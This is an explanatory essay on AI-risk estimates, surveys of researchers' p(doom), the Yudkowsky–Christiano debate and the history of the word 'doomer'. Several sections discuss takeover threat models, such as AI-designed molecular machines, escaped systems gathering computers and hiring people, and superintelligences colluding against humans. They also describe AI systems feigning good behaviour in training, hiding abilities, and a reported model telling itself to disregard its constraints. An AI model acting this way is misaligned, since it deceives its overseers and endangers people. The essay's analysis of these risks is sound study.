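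The commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles for this survey as 1%, 10% and 25%. The upper two agree with the press accounts, but his article is the only source for the lower one. If he is right, a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, and that non-experts have no consensus to trust. That is fair about the size of the risk, and such disagreement also makes "the experts are sure we are doomed" a poor description of the field.

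Neither survey is a good guide to the views of the people building the most advanced systems today. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the December 2024 survey think employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues used to find participants. The answers also predate the AI developments of 2025 and 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But wanting a slowdown, like signing an open letter, doesn't show how likely a person thinks extinction is.

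Most of the researchers in these surveys also do not count as concerned researchers here. Portfolio notes that when another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern. This is compatible with a median of 10%, since a person may think a disaster quite possible and still worry mostly about something nearer. The field-wide medians are therefore a poor substitute for the summit survey. They show that the typical AI researcher is far from certain of doom, which few critics of "doomers" would dispute.

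### Forecasters and lower bars for catastrophe

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants included specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports the tournament's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century as about 3%, but does not give separate figures for the two groups.

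Specialists and superforecasters differ widely on the risk of AI extinction by 2100. Seven answered exactly zero. Among the rest, 5% put the risk at about one in a million or lower, and 5% put it at 37% or higher. The second probability is nearly 400,000 times the first. A participant who answered 37% would still think survival more likely than not.

How researchers ask the question can matter as much as whom they ask. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the question's format. The lower estimates came from people who first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Survey respondents who answer "5%" may therefore just mean "very unlikely".

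AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives several reasons to doubt that respondents meant much smaller chances than they wrote. Someone who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would most naturally choose 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to read as attempts to express tiny chances. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers, though one would expect them to have come across other small probabilities and lowered their answers. This kind of distortion has also appeared in only one study so far. These points suggest that most people who answered 5% meant roughly that, though they do not show that 5% is correct.

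Other surveys produce alarming figures because they define catastrophe more broadly. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the chance of an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. That definition includes human extinction, but also disasters that seven billion people survive. A person's estimate of extinction should therefore be no higher than their answer to this question, at least over the same period.

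*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, seeing their peers' reasoning between rounds. They judged that 18 of the 24 each had a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe within five years if everyone carried on as usual. But a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. The result may be a good reason to take precautions, but it has almost no bearing on whether the experts expect humanity to end.

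### Who the surveys miss

People who think a risk is high are more likely to work on it, and people who work on it are more likely to attend a summit about it. The organisers acknowledge that their respondents selected themselves in this way. This is a serious flaw for estimating the true risk, because the summit excluded nearly everyone who had looked at the arguments and found them weak, but it matters less for finding out what concerned researchers believe.

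A more relevant problem is which concerned people the organisers invited. One critic thought that the guests came largely from a single intellectual circle and represented perhaps 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another listed groups that fall outside that circle:

- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and those close to it
- campaigners for a pause in AI development
- academic machine-learning researchers
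- people who study how many AI systems and institutions will interact
- people around Anthropic

An attendee replied that about half of these groups had decent representation.

More guests from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would probably have raised the median, and more academics would probably have lowered it. Fifty of the 59 respondents gave less than 70%. Even if the other nine all answered 90% or more, the organisers would need to have missed at least 42 more people who are nearly certain of doom, and nobody less worried, for such people to be a majority (51 of 101). The same calculation applies to attendees who answered but did not consent to publication. There may well be 42 such people in the world, but adding only them would bias the sample much more than leaving them out did.

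Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the questions in the 2023 AI Impacts survey and reports that Thomas Dietterich, a prominent machine-learning researcher, declined to take part after reading them. If many sceptics did the same, the results would overstate how worried the field is. Only 15% of the people contacted in 2023 responded, and about 10% did in 2024, so this effect could be large.

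AI Impacts replies that most people could not have known what the survey would ask when they decided whether to take it. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 for taking part. Extinction first came up on the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so very few left in protest. A 15% response rate is also normal for a survey with so many invitations.

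Enthusiasts for AI safety may have been keener to respond, but removing them would not change the median. Respondents who said they had previously thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. Only about 10% of respondents described the topic as a particular interest.

This only partly answers the objection, because it rules out a result driven by worried volunteers but not one driven by sceptics who stayed away. AI Impacts concedes that some people avoid the survey because of their opinions. It suggests that they might be as many as a tenth of non-respondents, based on an informal poll with only twelve replies, two of which gave a reason of this kind. Suppose that a tenth is right, that all of these people would have answered below 5%, and that the other non-respondents resemble the people who took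 part. The missing sceptics would then make up 8.5% of everyone contacted in 2023, and the true median would be the answer at roughly the 45th percentile of the survey's responses. According to AI Impacts, that answer is still 5%. If sceptics made up half of the non-respondents instead, the median would fall below 5%, but nobody has shown that they do.

AI Impacts also points to a bias that would lower the survey's estimates. Researchers who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment. The group says it cannot tell how much of the stated risk is extinction, because the question combined extinction with severe disempowerment and some respondents wrote about other outcomes. News reports that call the result a "risk of extinction" may therefore overstate that risk.

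If Scientific American is right that the surveys exaggerate AI researchers' fears, their real estimates are lower than the published 5% or 10%, and even further from certainty of disaster. A critic who makes this argument cannot consistently cite the same surveys as evidence that the field has given up hope.

A different group of respondents and a slightly different question can change the result considerably. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares answers from people at a Harvard event on the subject with those from the 2023 survey, using an adapted version of the general extinction question. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, and the mean was 50.5%. The 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the original question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

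Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, because people rarely spend an evening on a danger they consider imaginary. But the Harvard organisers also added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", which may have led people to leave out precautions they actually expected. Respondents chose from bands instead of typing a number, and more than two years of rapid progress in AI had passed. The comparison cannot separate these influences. It is a good reason to distrust any figure for "what people think about AI risk" that doesn't describe who was asked. Even in this audience, which was drawn by the topic, the median answer was about even odds, ten times the researchers' median.

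### Named estimates

Surveys don't show who gave which answer, so the table below lists ten people who worry about AI and have given a figure, from lowest to highest. They were answering different questions, so a higher figure does not always mean more worry.

| Person | Year | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Carlsmith, philosopher | 2021 | 5%, later above 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |
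| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | 2026 | above 10% | Extinction within the next decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | 2026 | at least 10% | Extinction |
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | 2024 | 10–20% | Existential risk, after allowing for others' views |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | 2023 | about 20% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | 2023 | 22% | AI takeover |
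| Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research | 2026 | about 35% | AI takeover within ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AI Security Institute | 2026 | about 50% | Extinction, if someone creates superintelligence |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 2026 | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2021 | 77% | The same six-step question as Carlsmith |

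Williams's figure is the least reliable. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives it in a note, citing a news report, and says only that he "reportedly" gave it. Smartmania reports Nanda's figure and adds that he considers even 10% absurdly high. Christiano gave his before his recent warnings of a near-term takeover, and he may well give a higher figure now.

These ten people are not a random sample, so there is no point in averaging their answers. Nanda and Irving, for example, spoke in a series of video interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Smartmania reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade had by then released twelve of its 22 recorded interviews.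 People at large AI companies have little reason to give such an interview if they privately put the risk at 2%, or if they put it at 60% but fear for their jobs.

The table does not support the claim that "the leaders" of the concerned researchers are certain of doom. Hinton and Bengio both give estimates of 20% or below, although Hinton's independent impression was above 50%. Estimates from the people in the table who lead safety work at an AI company or a research organisation range from just above 10% to 77%. The claim could hold only for a list of leaders dominated by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

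Existing lists of these estimates conflict, so anyone compiling such a table from them should check the original statements. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the best-known forecasters of AI progress, appears at about 20% in one list and at 70–80% in another. The numbers alone don't explain the difference. Smartmania quotes a recent warning from him that superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it. This warning sounds closer to the higher figure, but it describes what would happen *if* superintelligence arrived. The table omits him because the conflict remains unresolved.

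Even a careful newspaper can alter an estimate by accident. The body of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gives Hubinger's estimate as a greater than 10% chance of extinction "within the next decade", or by about 2036. The summary at the top says "this decade", which most readers would take to end in 2029 or 2030, about six years earlier. It also attributes the estimate to Anthropic's safety researchers in general, when Hubinger was giving his own.

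Nobody in the table reaches 90%, but some of the people who sound most sure of catastrophe avoid giving a number. Yudkowsky objects to the whole practice. Soares, whose 77% is five years old, told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he thinks the death of literally everyone on the planet is "the most likely outcome". Taken literally, this means only that he thinks it likelier than any alternative, though the title of his book with Yudkowsky is stronger. Together with the 95% answer from the summit, such statements make it reasonable to say that some concerned researchers think catastrophe nearly certain. The surveys suggest that these researchers are a small minority of those who worry about AI, but don't show exactly how small, particularly when their view is conditional on superintelligence being built.

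## Who does think catastrophe nearly certain, and what they claim

The best-known people who think catastrophe nearly certain are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares, its president, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review, quotes their comment on the claim in the book's title: "We do not mean that as hyperbole."

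Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, everyone will die. They argue that training does not reliably give an AI system the goals its developers intend, that a far more capable system with other goals would have a reason and the means to displace humans, and that humanity would get no second attempt. Many researchers who worry about AI risk accept some version of each premise but don't think the premises are strong enough to make catastrophe nearly certain.

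### Yudkowsky's position in 2022

AI Impacts lists Yudkowsky's probability that AGI kills everyone as about 1, citing his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. In the essay, he says he would settle for an AI that could carry out some world-protecting feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks humanity is not on course to manage even that.

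He thinks safe superintelligence is possible. If people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that turn out to work, he thinks they could probably build one in six months. He also thinks researchers could find those ideas themselves if they had a century and unlimited retries. He is pessimistic about what people can do with present methods, in the time available, when the first serious failure is fatal.

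Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had published a post known as "Death with Dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes it as ostensibly an April Fool's joke announcing a new strategy for MIRI. He was sincerely pessimistic, though the title was a joke. The post began, "It's obvious at this point that humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem".

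*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, says Yudkowsky claimed that humanity is very likely doomed and that the right response is to maximise the log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling of the odds counts equally, so raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% is worth about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. People who think they will probably fail can therefore still see a point in small improvements. The reply objects to "dying with dignity" as a way of thinking about this because it sounds demotivating and depressing.

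### Whether training can instil the right goals

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well on some measure, not by writing goals into it. Yudkowsky argues that this selects for good behaviour during training, which many different goals could produce. His main example is human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who left more descendants. Humans did not come to want that above everything else, and once they were intelligent enough, they invented contraception.

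A wrong goal might also go unnoticed until it was too late. Developers have to train a system while it is too weak to be dangerous, then rely on its goals staying the same once it is much stronger. Yudkowsky doesn't expect them to find a wrong goal by inspecting the system, because nobody can yet work out a system's plans from its internal numbers. If they build a detector for bad intentions and train the system against it, they partly select for bad intentions that the detector misses.

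Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He accepts much of the argument about training, including that rewarding a system for something doesn't generally make it want the reward. He also agrees that a sufficiently capable system could behave well in training whatever its motives, because good behaviour helps it keep its influence.

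But he considers natural selection a weak analogy, since developers can deliberately shape what they train. He prefers to compare training to animal breeding. If people bred humans for friendliness, he thinks those humans would quite likely be friendly across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly ones kept running the breeding carefully, it might not break down until abilities were far beyond those of present humans. He also thinks developers don't need to make one great leap from a weak system to a strong one, because they can keep training a system as its abilities grow.

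Yudkowsky answers that human evolution is the only known case of such a process producing general intelligence, and that the mismatch appeared late and quickly. He expects AI abilities to jump too, so that several safeguards fail at about the same time. Christiano calls the expectation of sharp jumps probably wrong and clearly overconfident. The disagreement matters because gradual growth would give developers a chance to correct a system's goals at each stage, which a sudden jump could take away.

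A commenter on Christiano's post raised a different objection, that humans reliably grow up caring about real things such as dogs and other people, so some learning process must be able to produce such goals. Another reader replied that this shows only that a mind can come to care about things in the world, not that a designer can choose which things, as developers would need to do.

### Reason and means to displace humans

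A superintelligence could be dangerous without hating people. Soares told Scripps News that if escaped AI systems had any goal that more computers would help them achieve, and no reason to preserve a habitat for humans, they would by default transform the world into one where humans cannot survive.

In 2021, Soares described how AIs might kill everyone in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thinks the main obstacle to building a decisive weapon is the quality of thought it requires. Living cells already contain molecular machinery, so he argues that an AI that understood proteins well enough could design machines that spread unnoticed through human bodies and then kill everyone at once. With an internet connection, it could obtain money and hire people for the physical work. Soares also expects such abilities to arrive abruptly, because a design that is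 90% complete doesn't yield a weapon that is 90% as effective.

In his replies to Soares's comments, Joseph Carlsmith pointed out that the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and that it took years before aeroplanes could cross the Atlantic. He found it harder to describe how AI could take over without nanotechnology, biotechnology or almost unlimited hacking, but allowed that the greatest danger may come from methods nobody has thought of yet.

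Christiano agrees that humanity would have very little chance of keeping control if extremely powerful AI systems with the wrong goals already existed. He doubts that they would appear in a world otherwise like today's. He expects that before any AI can build nanotechnology, weaker systems will have either killed people in less exotic ways or greatly advanced human research. He also doubts that a system could hide its abilities while it waited to strike, because developers train for impressive results, which would select against systems that hold back.

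Yudkowsky doesn't think having many AI systems would protect anyone. He expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. Christiano replies that this protection need not depend on what the systems would choose to do, because developers could train them to find convincing flaws in each other's proposals.

Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, gave Scripps News a more practical objection. He said blueprints for chemical weapons are already online, but controls on materials and ordinary law enforcement keep the weapons rare. Soares answered that he worries about an AI that can start from almost nothing and develop better technology than ours. Xing called this kind of appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving".

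A beginner at chess can be sure of losing to a strong program without knowing which moves it will play, so Soares does not need to predict the exact method an AI would use. But chess has fixed rules, and the pieces are already on the board. An AI in the physical world would need materials, equipment and probably experiments, and a critic can reasonably ask how far intelligence alone would make up for a lack of them. Even a successful takeover might leave people alive, as Christiano's 2023 estimates allow in about half of cases. The argument is therefore stronger as a case that humans would lose control than that everyone would die.

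### Whether anyone can learn before the critical attempt

Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having to get everything important right the first time. He cites the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, whose organisers thought a small group of scientists could make a significant advance in artificial intelligence in one summer. They underestimated the problem, but the field survived and learned from its failures. If the first failure with a superintelligence kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from it.

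Christiano accepts that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but he accuses Yudkowsky of moving from that claim to a different one, that researchers can't learn anything useful beforehand. He argues that they can already study small-scale models of the failures they fear, including AI systems that behave well in order to deceive their developers. He also expects that AI able to double the pace of AI research would greatly speed up alignment research. He adds that in almost every field, checking a solution is much easier than coming up with one.

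Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear only once a system is capable enough to be dangerous. He thinks a fix developed on a harmless imitation of the problem would almost certainly break inside a superintelligence. He also doesn't think humans could check a plan whose consequences they can't foresee, written by a system that might be trying to fool them. Christiano agrees that failing to solve deception could be fatal, but says researchers who did solve it could then study the problems behind it.

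Christiano thinks companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it before they go further. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, though not much harder scientifically. He also has little confidence that governments will respond well, and says the response to COVID lowered his confidence further.

In September 2026, Scripps News reported that OpenAI had found new misaligned behaviour in its models, including an unreleased model that instructed itself to "disregard its normal constraints". The finding supports both Yudkowsky's premise that training does not reliably produce the intended behaviour and Christiano's expectation that some failures will appear while people can still study them. It does not show whether lessons from such failures would carry over to a superintelligence.

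### From plausible premises to near-certainty

Someone can find each of the three premises convincing and still not think catastrophe nearly certain, because the argument needs all three to be true. If they gave each premise a 90% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, the chance that all three are true would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. To reach 90% overall, they would need to give each premise about 96.5% on average.

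In his 2021 comments, Soares warned about the opposite mistake, which he calls the multi-stage fallacy. Splitting a claim into many steps can make it look less likely than it is, particularly if people forget to judge each step assuming the earlier ones are true, or overlook other routes to the same outcome. For instance, an AI that someone deployed by accident could cause a catastrophe, but the deployment step in Carlsmith's argument covers only systems that people find attractive to deploy.

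There may also be several routes to safety. Christiano argues that researchers have many different hopes for alignment, and that most of the objections in Yudkowsky's list do not concern the plans Christiano considers central. As an invented example, if five independent approaches each had a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Someone who is nearly certain of failure has to explain why all five would fail, perhaps because they share the same obstacle. Yudkowsky believes there is such an obstacle. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky raises many good considerations but draws conclusions much stronger than his arguments support.

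### Responses to the 2025 book

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who has worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, recommended their book to general readers in his 2025 review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, though he rejected the book's thesis. He thought its first two parts gave lay readers the best available explanation of the basic case.

Shlegeris is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's. But superintelligence might be decades away, or arrive after people have spent years working with AI much more powerful than today's. Researchers would then have far more experience of systems causing harm that nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that these differences would not change the outcome, and Shlegeris complains that they say almost nothing about why. He would have been "entirely on board"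 with a book arguing that survival is uncertain and that AI companies are not on track to show that their systems are safe.

Clara Collier reached a similar view. In *More Was Possible*, her review for Asterisk magazine, she found the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but significantly less coherent. In a later comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to her review, she said she would agree there was "an unacceptably high chance" of everyone dying, but objected that the authors had tried to prove that current techniques *must* fail, when she thought only that they *might*.

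The philosopher William MacAskill describes the risk of AI takeover as high but not extremely high, "e.g. 1%-40%", and has put his own estimate at 1–10%. He gave the wider range in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post by MIRI's Rob Bensinger. Bensinger had complained that critics caricature the book as dismissing all present safety work as irrelevant, when the book says the work is insufficient. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that it is insufficient, when researchers may get help from advanced AI and find ways to buy extra time.

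One reader asked how anyone could be confident that the work *would* be sufficient. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't justify putting the risk at 95%, because someone who puts it at 30% isn't confident that the work will be sufficient either.

In an exchange below the same post, Bensinger told Shlegeris that MIRI cares far more about whether people support measures such as a slowdown than about whether they put the risk at 20–50% or higher. Shlegeris replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to centre their book on the stronger claim, so reviewers could reasonably judge the book on that claim.

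### Certain if built, or certain to happen

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes Yudkowsky and Soares as claiming that if the AI companies succeed in what they are trying to do, life on Earth will end. This is more accurate than Reason's description, which has them believing that AI research will inevitably produce superintelligence, which will inevitably kill everyone. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does not treat superintelligence as inevitable. Its title is conditional, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

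To take invented figures, suppose someone thinks there is a 95% chance of catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, and a 60% chance that anyone will. The risk from superintelligence built this way is 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. If a treaty cut the chance of building it to 10%, that risk would fall to 9.5%, even though the person's 95% estimate had not changed. Other routes to catastrophe, such as a takeover by less advanced AI, would add to both totals.

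AI Impacts records that in 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Critch put the chance that humanity would not survive the next 50 years at 80%. He was nearly certain, at above 90%, only if there was no major international effort to regulate how people use AI.

Scripps News asked Thomas Larsen, a former MIRI employee now at the AI Futures Project, whether the current path would lead to superintelligence. He answered with a similar condition: "It's going to happen unless we take deliberate steps to stop it."

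People who campaign for a ban can't regard the outcome as settled, because a ban would be pointless if catastrophe were coming either way. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI expected to give policy and communications a higher priority than research. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls giving a single p(doom) "defeatist" and recommends several probabilities, one for each way society might respond. It distinguishes people who think the world mostly can't prevent catastrophe from people who think it can but won't. If the public mistakes the second view for the first, high estimates could discourage efforts to prevent catastrophe.

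MacAskill worries that the book could have this effect. Readers who are sure that governments will never agree to a decades-long ban may conclude that humanity is doomed and that no other work on AI risk is worth doing. He once tried to persuade a wealthy potential donor, who took the risk of AI takeover very seriously, to fund AI safety. He failed because the donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which the donor considered hopeless.

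People who want a ban may not expect to get one. In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that humanity could not just decide not to build AGI, because suitable chips were everywhere and weaker developers would soon catch up with any that held back. He thought only a complete halt to progress in both hardware and software would prevent this, and he saw little prospect of one. It is therefore fair to describe him at that time as nearly certain of catastrophe overall, not just if someone built superintelligence.

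### How the holders differ

In his 2021 comments on Carlsmith's report, Soares reduced its six-step argument to three steps and estimated a 77% chance of existential catastrophe. He gave an 85% chance that developers would be able to build the relevant kind of AI by 2070. If they could, he gave a 95% chance that safe systems would prove much harder to build than dangerous ones that still looked attractive to deploy. If both were true, he gave a 95% chance of existential catastrophe. He was therefore nearly certain of catastrophe if the technology became feasible by 2070 (0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%), but not certain overall.

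Most of his hope came from the possibility that humanity had more time than he expected, and he would have given much better odds if AGI came after 2070. He thought 77% was probably a little too low. In 2026 he said that extinction is the most likely outcome, which is consistent with 77% or a much higher figure.

MIRI's staff have not all agreed either. In Bensinger's 2021 poll, five people from the institute estimated the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended. They answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, though five answers can't represent the whole organisation.

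Even Yudkowsky rejects some of the certainty others attribute to him. Geoffrey Hinton once suggested in an interview that Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* denies this and calls that degree of confidence "insane."

Yampolskiy has given figures of 99.9% and above. Unlike Yudkowsky, who thinks that people could control a superintelligence if they had the right ideas, he argues that *permanent* control is impossible, and compares it to a perpetual motion machine. Safeguards would have to hold against every future system, however capable, for as long as such systems existed. Since one failure could be enough, he expects humans to lose control eventually.

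The argument is strongest if the risk never falls. With a constant 1% risk each year, humanity's chance of avoiding disaster would be about 37% after a century and below 1% after five centuries. But if the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never exceed 2%. Disaster would then be unlikely, even though nobody could guarantee safety. To show that disaster is nearly certain, Yampolskiy has to show that the risk stays high. He can argue that AI systems will keep improving while their human overseers do not, whereas an opponent can argue that well-aligned systems would help control later ones.

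His certainty also depends on someone building superintelligence, and he urges people not to build it. But he and Yudkowsky have reason to want different kinds of ban. A pause of several decades might give researchers time to find methods that work, if Yudkowsky is right. In Yampolskiy's view, a temporary ban would only delay the catastrophe, because no amount of research would make superintelligence permanently safe.

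## How the word "doomer" became attached to AI risk

People were calling themselves doomers long before anyone used the word for Yudkowsky or Yampolskiy. In the mid-2000s the word was common on internet forums about peak oil, the point when the world's oil supply would begin to decline. Forum members who adopted the name expected society to collapse soon afterwards. One of them, the Canadian Paul Chefurka, ran a website that urged readers to prepare their homes and consider not having children. Not all of them despaired. Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger who wrote survival advice for his fellow doomers, recommended a positive attitude because "Hard times don't last, hard people do."

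The word took on a gloomier meaning over the next decade. In September 2018 users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, began sharing a cartoon of "Doomer", a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had "simply stopped trying". It was one of a family of mocking caricatures with names modelled on "boomer". The next year the word reached a general audience during arguments over a New Yorker essay by the novelist Jonathan Franzen, who thought climate catastrophe could no longer be avoided. The climate scientist Michael Mann complained that the "doomist framing" of a similar paper would lead to the same inaction as denying climate change. So before the word was used much about AI, it already suggested someone who was sure of disaster and had perhaps given up.

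The word "doomer" entered arguments about AI around 2022 and 2023. One regular Twitter user had the impression that it was used mostly by people who rejected the case for AI risk and meant it as an insult. But some people in Berkeley who took the risk seriously, including some at Open Philanthropy, used it as a convenient name for a set of pessimistic views. By June 2023 the Pessimists Archive, a project that documents past panics about technology, had called Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who died in 1964, the "original AI doomer".

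### The TIME article

By 2023, Yudkowsky had spent about twenty years trying to persuade the AI industry that it was in danger of killing everyone. That March, an article in TIME brought his argument to a far larger audience outside the field. He was responding to the open letter that called for a six-month pause, which he thought asked for much too little. He wrote that AI had taken more than sixty years to get from the first ideas to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. "If we go ahead on this everyone will die," he wrote, which was a near-certain prediction of doom, but one conditional on development continuing.

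Much of the attention went to Yudkowsky's passage on enforcement. He wrote that nuclear powers in the agreement should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre and accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs elsewhere. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, is blunt but defensible, because he did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. The article went further, reporting that he wanted the world to threaten to nuke countries that continued AI research. He had written about airstrikes and running a risk of nuclear war, but had not proposed a nuclear threat.

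A reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, began following Yudkowsky on Twitter. Other people who worried about AI disagreed over whether any of this helped them. One commenter wrote that the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for those who, like the commenter, put it below 20%. Another expected to lose credibility with people who were sympathetic to AI safety but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. A third thought the public might once have judged everyone by Yudkowsky, but that this was becoming less likely now that Geoffrey Hinton and others were speaking up too.

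### Andreessen and the critics of 2023

About ten weeks after the TIME article, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published a 7,000-word reply to people worried about AI. He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023).

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, divided supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after the two groups that gained from Prohibition in the United States. The Baptists sincerely believe in the danger, while the Bootleggers expect to profit from rules that keep competitors out. He wrote that the Baptists wanted restrictions ranging from a ban on AI development to airstrikes on data centres and nuclear war, and he linked to Yudkowsky's article as evidence. A few sentences later he described "these Baptists' position" as already calling for physical violence.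 Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay, objected that Yudkowsky is "scarcely a typical critic of AI" and that Andreessen had treated Yudkowsky's extremity as characteristic of the whole group. Jacobs was right, since the open letter's signatories had asked for a pause and had not mentioned bombing.

Andreessen used "doomer" in three different ways. He called extinction "the first and original AI doomer risk", which would make anyone worried about extinction a doomer. In a passage quoted in Silicon Republic's *A16z's Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults*, he blamed a "cult" for "a set of AI risk doomers" who sound extreme, which is closer to meaning people who are nearly certain of doom. He used the word most broadly when he wrote that AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers "are paid to be doomers". That could include people who don't fear extinction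 at all. As TechTarget explains, AI ethicists mostly study present harms such as racial bias, and some of them consider talk of extinction a distraction from that work.

Andreessen argued that people should discount what these professionals say because of who pays them. The same reasoning would apply to him, since his firm invests in AI companies. Neither side's financial interest settles whether its argument is sound.

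Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also used the word on social media for people who warned of extinction. If he is right that machines won't on their own develop a drive to preserve themselves, a 10% estimate is as mistaken as a 95% one, so he had little reason to distinguish between the people who gave them.

Effective accelerationists, or e/accs, are an online movement that wants people to build AI as quickly as possible. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, told TechTarget that they were among the main drivers of the talk about doomerism. He called the word "doomer" "basically a group signifier". Speakers use it to show that they are e/accs and that they consider someone else an opponent. They can use the word this way without having a precise probability of doom in mind.

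### From insult to category

Journalists soon began using "doomers" as a name for one side of the AI debate. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days. An essay in Prospect, a British magazine, presented the crisis as a clash between two schools of thought. It reported that some board members believed AI "could lead to the destruction of humanity", and that such thinkers were known as doomers. A doomer in this sense only has to believe that destruction is possible. The essay's writer, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, was not trying to mock anyone. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), a Harvard research centre with which he is affiliated, quoted his view that doomers and accelerationists alike "sincerely believe" in what they propose.

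In March 2024 The New Yorker published "Among the A.I. Doomsayers", Andrew Marantz's profile of the AI safety scene around Berkeley. One of its central figures was Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who in 2023 had estimated a 19% chance of a takeover by AI systems with bad goals. "Doomsayer" normally means someone who predicts disaster, but Grace thought this kind of takeover probably wouldn't happen.

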